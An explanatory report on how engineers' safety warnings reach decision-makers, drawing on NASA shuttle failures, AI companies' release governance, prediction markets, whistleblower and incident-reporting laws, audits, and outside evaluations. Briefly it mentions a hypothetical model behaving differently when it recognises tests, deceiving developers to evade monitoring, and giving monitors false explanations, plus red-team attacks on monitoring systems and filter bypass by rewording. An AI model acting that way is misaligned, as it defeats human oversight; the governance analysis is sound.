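Looking only at failed releases could badly distort the April 2025 case. Suppose a company makes 100 updates to a model and its expert testers feel uneasy about 30 of them. Six updates turn out to have a serious problem, and the testers were uneasy about five of those six. A journalist who looks only at the failures will find that experts gave a warning five times out of six. But the other 25 warnings were false alarms, and if the company had blocked every update its testers were uneasy about, it would have delayed 25 good ones.

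The warnings would still be useful, because in this example about 17 per cent of the updates that worried the testers have a serious problem, compared with just over 1 per cent of the rest. That is a good reason to spend another few days on an update that feels wrong, but a poor reason to cancel it automatically. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its apology, and it didn't say how often testers had been uneasy about one that turned out fine. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

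Warnings that executives heed can also go unrecorded. Before the code red, Google was cautious about releasing chatbots, and some of its product and engineering staff blamed the company's public commitment to ethics for its slowness. Because Google didn't release the products, it is hard to tell whether any given delay prevented harm or was pointless.

According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because of a scare over biological weapons. The alarm may have been false, and it became public because Graham, who was in charge of the testing, talked about it. He remembered the day of the scare as "fun and interesting". Even after a lot of analysis, his team wasn't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic eventually released it.

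## How a company can bring engineers' knowledge to its decision-makers

Companies have procedures for passing engineers' knowledge to decision-makers, but the knowledge can get lost on the way or reach someone who is free to ignore it. Both happened in NASA's shuttle programme at different times after *Challenger*.

### The missing pictures of *Columbia*

The shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and e-mailed a report and video clips around NASA and its contractors, but nobody knew how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Images from American spy satellites might have shown the damage.

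In an account that Spaceflight Now reprinted, the accident's investigators counted three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, told colleagues she couldn't find out who wanted the images. She then told the Defense Department's liaison, "I don't think we need to pursue this," according to Aerospace America.

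The engineers assessing the strike did want the images, but they had sent their request through their own engineering managers instead of the mission's chain of command. They heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need". To do that, they had to know how bad the damage was, and they wanted the images to find that out. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof the night before *Challenger* flew. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the assessment, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal close to irresponsible, but he never sent it. *Columbia* broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

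Steven Wallace, one of the investigators, later said that Ham and other managers had "really suppressed open communications". Ham said that everyone had been trying to do the right thing with the best information they had. Both could be right, since managers can discourage questions without meaning to.

### An authority with no launch date to meet

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, rule on every request to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. If such an authority had existed in the 1980s, the booster project could not have decided on its own to stop classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, so its engineers would have less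 reason to call a doubtful result acceptable. The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety oversight at every level, according to a summary reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

Putting engineers in an independent office would not have solved every problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the programme's engineers, as well as its managers, had been "clearly overconfident". Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which returned safely, so independent engineers might have accepted foam strikes just as easily.

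NASA's later record is mixed. In 2005 an outside task group accepted NASA's plans for the authority, but found that the agency had not fully met 3 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. All three concerned falling debris or the damage it could do. When *Discovery* flew that July, a large piece of foam broke off.

A better test of the new arrangements came in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching *Discovery* again until engineers had redesigned more of the foam. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their case and approved the launch anyway. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely, but this is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since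 *Columbia* had returned safely 27 times before it was lost.

In 2003 the managers in charge didn't grasp how worried the engineers were. In 2006 the person in charge did, but he disagreed with them about how much risk to accept. The engineers' view reached the top without engineers having the final say. That is roughly what we would expect if the reforms worked, although one launch can't show that they made the difference.

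### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive helps set the schedule and budget and also decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Neither company has an authority as independent of schedule and budget pressures as the one the *Columbia* investigators wanted.

| Company | Who can stop a release | Engineers' direct route to that person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names; the board can reverse the decision | None in the Preparedness Framework; test results go through the Safety Advisory Group |
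| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve | Yes, on paper: both receive written internal criticism, and the officer can receive reports of breaches |
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum | Not described in its safety framework |

Of the three companies, Google's decision-makers are the hardest to identify. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a model that has reached one of the company's thresholds goes to outside users. The framework doesn't name this body. In a separate report, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and that a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forum. The framework's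 section on governance is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section "thin", which seems fair, since an engineer couldn't learn from it whom she had to persuade.

Anthropic's procedure doesn't cover what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. The officer is also a member of staff, and so presumably works for the chief executive.

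Engineers at any of these companies can still write to the chief executive, and some probably do. A formal route matters more to a junior researcher who has never met the chief executive and doesn't want to seem alarmist.

### Deciding in advance what would count as dangerous

A capability threshold works best if the company writes it down before anyone knows the results. NASA officials described erosion a third of the way through an O-ring as "a safety factor of three" only after the rings had started to erode. If they had agreed in advance that any erosion would stop the flights, they would have had to break a rule openly to keep flying.

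OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance on its automated tests would indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. Google also sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic (2026) says its own thresholds pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, but the filters exist, and OpenAI's response to its Astra model in August also suggests that thresholds can affect decisions.

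A model can stay near a threshold for a long time without clearly crossing it. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but somebody had to judge which cases were doubtful.

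A company can also fail to keep its rules up to date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days after it announced, in August 2026, that Astra might have reached that level.

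Checks just before release may also come too late, since a model can do harm while staff train or use it. OpenAI added a test of Astra's behaviour that could block even internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, went further and argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

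### Advisory groups and boards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings together test results that no single engineer would normally see. The group reads a report on a model's abilities and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. After reading the report on safeguards, it can recommend release, request more testing or propose stricter conditions.

The group's members serve for one year, and the company's leaders can reappoint them. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the rotation was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. New members may well notice a fault that their predecessors had come to accept. But a member who hopes to be reappointed has a reason not to challenge the leaders too much. It would help to know how often the group has advised against a release and how often the leaders went ahead anyway. OpenAI's framework doesn't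 require the company to publish either figure.

A board can only correct an executive if it learns about the disagreement. The safety committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the company's leaders, so what it learns depends heavily on whether directors know what to ask for. Helen Toner reportedly found out about the missing GPT-4 safety approvals only because she asked for proof. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and the trust receive staff criticism of each Risk Report along with the report. Directors can therefore read the objections without asking, though normally only after the decision.

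### Where an objection can go

If the company that makes the hypothetical model Larch used Anthropic's procedure, the interpretability researcher would read the draft report and write that Larch may have left its log on only because it recognised the tests. Her comment would go to the chief executive with the report, and later to the board. Her team lead could not reword it as "preliminary evidence of test awareness", so the mum effect would matter less.

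If 80 colleagues comment on a draft, the chief executive may still miss an engineer's objection by skimming the comments, or read only someone else's wording of it in a summary. It might be better to ask each critic for a probability and the single result that would change their mind. "I put the chance that the log goes off at 3 per cent per run, and I would drop that to 0.1 per cent if it stayed on with the test-recognition pattern suppressed" is harder to water down in a summary than "I have concerns".

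Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let staff report suspected breaches of their safety frameworks. At Anthropic, employees can do this anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. The officer also approves releases, so without these rules they would be investigating complaints about their own decisions. Boeing had a similar problem when managers investigated complaints from their own reporting lines.

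The main weakness of these channels is that they are meant for reporting broken rules. AIWI pointed out that an earlier version of Anthropic's reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A belief gap would do the most harm if Larch's chief executive followed every step, read the researcher's objection and released the model anyway, but he wouldn't have broken any rule and she would have nothing to report.

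The breaches that Anthropic has disclosed were small. According to an October 2024 review, whose results appear in the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of other tests. The company considered the risk minimal. Leaving out those techniques could have mattered more than the delay.

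### Prediction markets inside companies

A prediction market gives people a reason to reveal what they know without confronting anyone. Employees trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a product launches by June and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively think the chance is about 70 per cent. An engineer who knows the product is running late can profit by selling, which will lower the price.

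Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company, identified in a draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) as Koch Industries. The markets improved on experts' forecasts at all three companies, even though they had few traders and some of the traders had a stake in the outcome. They cut the mean squared error by as much as 25 per cent. Because the errors are squared, a cut of that size would reduce a typical miss of 10,000 cars to about 8,700. That is a useful improvement, but executives with the old forecast wouldn't have been badly misinformed.

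The prediction markets at Google were also too optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Engineers and other quantitative staff were overrepresented among both the traders and the successful traders, so this wasn't a case of pessimistic engineers correcting optimistic executives. People who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so a hundred traders may have held far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

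The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote about the later study in a Marginal Revolution post titled *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted such markets, replied that it depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them. Perhaps the forecasts weren't worth the effort, or perhaps managers disliked a public price that showed their project was late. Google later tried again with a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

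An AI company could use a market to forecast whether Larch will pass a particular test by March. A market would be much less useful for forecasting a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance, because hardly anyone will tie up money to correct a price from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent. Also, if the chief executive cancels a release because the market price suggests it will go badly, nobody finds out whether the traders were right.

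### Keeping score

A company can get some of the same benefit by asking executives and engineers for probabilities and calculating their Brier scores. If executives give Larch a 0.9 chance of passing a test, engineers give it a 0.6 chance, and it fails, their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.36. The engineers did better, though they also thought Larch would probably pass.

The company repeats the exercise with 20 tests of Larch's abilities and 20 tests of its safeguards to learn which group to trust on each subject. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each group gives the same probability every time.

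| Type of test | Passed | Executives' average error (0.9 each time) | Engineers' average error (0.6 each time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 18 of 20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Safeguards | 12 of 20 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over all 40 tests, both groups score 0.21. But the executives are better at predicting what Larch can do, while the engineers are better at predicting whether its safeguards will hold. On safeguards, the executives did worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 0.5 to every question. The chief executive would then have good reason to doubt his own confidence the next time he and his engineers disagreed about a safeguard, even if he didn't accept that engineers are wiser in general.

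Twenty tests is still a small sample. If Larch had passed three more of the safeguard tests, the two groups would have tied. The choice of questions could also favour one side, since executives who picked only tests that Larch was sure to pass would look well informed. Letting each group write half the questions would help. Scores also can't cover a danger that nobody knows how to test for, which may be the most important one.

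### When executives rewrite the rules

Executives who write the rules can also change them when the rules become inconvenient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

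Anthropic changed its public safety commitments in February 2026. Until then, it had committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promised to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

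Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, making it hard to convince others to act. Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since a RAND study had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

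The last argument could justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and Anthropic could have made it just as easily in 2023, when it made this one. The timing also looks awkward. Two weeks before the revision, the company had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. The revision replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

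In Anthropic's favour, raising the threshold didn't save it much work, because it had already written the kind of risk report that crossing the old one would have required. It also announced and explained the change before reaching the levels it thought it couldn't handle alone. And it retained a narrower promise to delay. If it has a model that crosses the new threshold, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But its leaders would have to judge how close competitors were, and engineers might disagree with them about that too.

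Revisions can also add constraints. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

A company's own rules therefore can't bind leaders who have the board's support, as the objection says. But written rules make it harder for those leaders to change course unnoticed. When Lawrence Mulloy waived the restriction on shuttle launches six times in a row, his superiors didn't know. By contrast, Anthropic's employees could compare the old and new versions of its policy line by line, and complain or leave.

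A company could go further by delaying the effect of any change that weakens a rule. Suppose Larch fails a test it must pass before release, and the chief executive thinks the test is unreasonable. If a weaker rule could apply only to models whose training began after the company published the rule, he would still have to hold Larch back. He could change the test for the next model, and his engineers would have months to explain any objections.

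## Whistleblower law, audits and independent testing

A chief executive with the board's support can rewrite a company's safety rules but not a statute. California, New York and Illinois now have laws for frontier developers, and the European Union has begun enforcing its AI Act against them. Such laws could give executives information that their colleagues left out, or require them to act on information they would rather discount.

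Suppose a company makes a model called Larch, and one of its engineers maintains a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The executives believe the filter stops 99 per cent of these requests. She has found that with patient rewording, about one in ten gets through. Her managers have heard this but think her prompts are unrealistic. Everyone is sincere, and as far as she knows the company has broken no law.

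### What California protects

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists or outside safety organisations.

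The engineer is probably covered, since her job is to reduce a catastrophic danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that courts may have to decide who qualifies, because the definition could cover most security staff or only part of a safety team. A contractor with the same evidence would probably have no protection, although companies often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

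She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the leaky filter creates a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Her filter fits the first category. If she instead maintained a filter against hacking and feared that criminals would direct Larch to attack a hospital, the risk wouldn't qualify under LawAI's reading, because people would be in charge. A hundred deaths in separate incidents might not qualify either. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a serious danger to one person.

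SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and any employee can report a violation. But a statement doesn't violate the ban if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The engineer therefore has a stronger legal position if she thinks the executives are lying about the filter than if she thinks they are mistaken.

She could go to the attorney general, but LawAI sees no clear mandate for that office to intervene when nobody has broken a law. Reporting internally may help more. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously and must update them every month. At least once a quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Her one-in-ten figure could reach the board this way even if her managers still disagreed with it, but it might arrive too late,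 since OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model.

A lawsuit would deter a company from punishing a whistleblower more than a fine would. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to LawAI. A company counts as large under SB 53 once its revenue passes $500 million a year, and at that rate it takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. In a lawsuit, once the whistleblower showed that her report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

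### Europe and the federal bill

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models. They can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Commission's AI Office has promised to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

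AIWI notes that contractors and suppliers can use the channel too. Protection from retaliation began in August 2026 and covers only people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office her findings about the filter but couldn't rely on EU law to protect her job.

A colleague in Paris would be better placed than either of them in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an inadequate filter might itself be a breach, even if she thought no law had been broken. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained formal powers to investigate and enforce these duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". That may suit a disagreement about a filter, since officials could ask to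 see her prompts without first accusing anybody.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The engineer could argue that relying on a leaky filter was such a failure, though the company would answer that it had considered her evidence and disagreed.

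Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), an employee could take her concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and double the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups have backed the act. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, so its protections were not yet in force.

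### Incident reports

Companies themselves must report some events. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, gives the developer 72 hours from deciding that an incident has happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

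That second trigger matters when executives and engineers disagree. The duty falls on the company, and facts known only to its engineers may well count as facts the company has learned. If engineers have the evidence on Monday, the deadline may still be Thursday, even if the chief executive wants another two weeks to consider it.

But most belief gaps would never trigger a report. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three involve actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The company might have to report Larch for giving its monitors false explanations during ordinary work by staff, but it wouldn't have to report a disagreement between an engineer and her managers about a filter nobody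 had yet bypassed to cause harm.

Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York will require the same. Someone senior therefore has to approve a written account of dangers that customers and investors never see. These reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public won't see them either. California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Its attorney general will do the same for reports from covered employees, though a low number could mean that there were few problems or that employees were afraid to report them.

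### Audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028, large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, which includes following their own safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

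The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version legislators considered before the signing, gives auditors unredacted copies of what the company publishes and any other material they reasonably need. Auditors must also assess whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them enough power. This could reveal that a company's safety chief has no authority to delay a launch.

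Audits are good at catching differences between what executives think their company does and what it actually does. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. Employees could not have blown the whistle if none of them had noticed the gap, but an auditor might have found it without knowing any biology, by comparing the company's written policy with its settings.

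The problem with Larch's filter would be harder for an auditor to catch. Suppose the company promises in its framework to test the filter every quarter against 1,000 known prompts. It does so, the filter stops 990, and the auditor correctly reports that the company kept its promise. But the engineer's reworded prompts aren't among the 1,000. Unless the auditor interviews her or asks to see dissenting results, the audit may make the executives more confident in the number she disputes.

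Auditors will need people who can recognise a weak test. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start date gave auditors roughly a year and a half to build that expertise. About a year of that remains.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators can question whether a test supports the company's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it objected to the staff survey behind the report. METR also published the terms on which it worked.

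Anthropic and METR had a nondisclosure agreement. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small team at METR an unpublished supplement, which included an internal review of the report, the survey questions, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The team could talk to Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report. But it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with staff.

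METR (2025) also interviewed key employees in an earlier review. Such interviews can reveal belief gaps because employees may voice doubts that the company's report leaves out. The interviews' usefulness depends on who chooses the employees and whether a manager or lawyer sits in.

METR wants future agreements to drop the veto that Anthropic held over the 2026 review but didn't use. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared, and if Anthropic had redacted anything, METR could have said so. Even so, if companies can block reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than those that are blocked.

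METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies on different terms. None could veto the final report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. But any of them could have withdrawn partway through, and a company that can withdraw has some power over what evaluators write. Each could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

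In describing its review of the Risk Report, METR says it sent drafts to Anthropic but doesn't mention presenting them to the board. Directors could read the version published on 8 May, but by then customers had been using the model for months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, which makes it more likely that an evaluator's doubts will reach someone who can press the chief executive about them.

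Executives and engineers can both learn something new from hands-on testing. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. In October, METR published similar findings about OpenAI. Before those tests, a chief executive and the engineers who built the monitoring could have agreed about how well it worked and still been wrong.

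### Lessons from pilots and fraud cases

In December 1974, a TWA aircraft approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before they share what they learn. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, has received more than two million reports.

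Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violations in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report honest mistakes, even ones that broke a rule.

An AI version could collect warnings like the engineer's before anyone was hurt, without requiring her to prove a violation or a risk to more than 50 people. But a pilot's report is one of thousands, while a report about a new model's biological weapons filter could have come from only a handful of companies, and perhaps one team, so removing her name wouldn't hide her from her managers. The immunity would also need redesigning, because she isn't reporting her own mistake.

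The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited employees with 17 per cent of detections, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

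Financial rewards made a difference to how many frauds employees exposed. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. SB 53 offers no such reward, and the federal bill would only compensate people for retaliation. The study also counted only frauds that somebody exposed, and an employee who has seen forged accounts has much clearer evidence than one who thinks a filter is letting through things it should block. The study is good evidence that insiders notice things auditors miss, but a poor guide to how often an AI engineer would be right.

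### Would executives rather not know?

Legal duties could make executives less willing to hear bad news. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an executive can claim that excuse more easily if they never received an engineer's memo about weak safeguards. The company's lawyers might then tell staff to discuss such problems by phone instead of in writing. Executives would learn less as a result, so the law would widen the gap between their beliefs and the engineers'.

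The statutes partly counter deliberate ignorance by making some information hard to avoid. Directors must see internal reports every quarter, and New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the chief executive has made up their mind. A court may also not accept deliberate ignorance as reasonable. But these provisions work only once someone has written something down. An engineer who expects her company's lawyers to treat a memo as a liability may decide not to write it. Aviation made some honest reports safer to file than to withhold, but none of these AI laws gives a company a similar benefit for recording doubts about its own safeguards.

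A second worry is that disclosure could help thieves or terrorists. The engineer's prompts show how to defeat the filter, so each extra copy is dangerous. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

This is a good reason to control who receives the details, but not to keep regulators and directors from learning that a problem exists. The engineer can leave out the prompts that work and still report that one request in ten gets through. The Illinois bill's text would let a developer make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it. SB 53 also limits who receives the details by protecting only reports to a short list of recipients, so it would not protect her if the authorities ignored her and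 she turned to a journalist.

### Which gaps the checks can reach

Whether any of this helps with Larch's filter depends on why the executives think it works so well.

| Why the engineer and the executives disagree | Check most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The executives trust a test they know only from a summary | Outside testing with new prompts | The company usually decides what evaluators can see |
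| A manager softened her finding | Anonymous reports that directors must see | They may arrive after the release |
| The executives know it leaks and say otherwise | The ban on misleading statements, with protection for staff who report violations | Someone has to prove what the executives knew |
| She is wrong, and real attackers do much worse than she does | Outside testing | A whistleblower report alone would spread her mistake |
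| Nobody can yet measure how well the filter works | More research | An audit could make a guess look like a finding |

These checks do little about a difference in values. A chief executive who accepts that the filter misses one request in ten and releases Larch anyway has already understood the warning. The three state laws can penalise the company for breaking its own safety framework, but they don't set a maximum leak rate for that framework. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks is closer to such a limit, though the AI Office would still have to show that stopping nine requests in ten wasn't enough.
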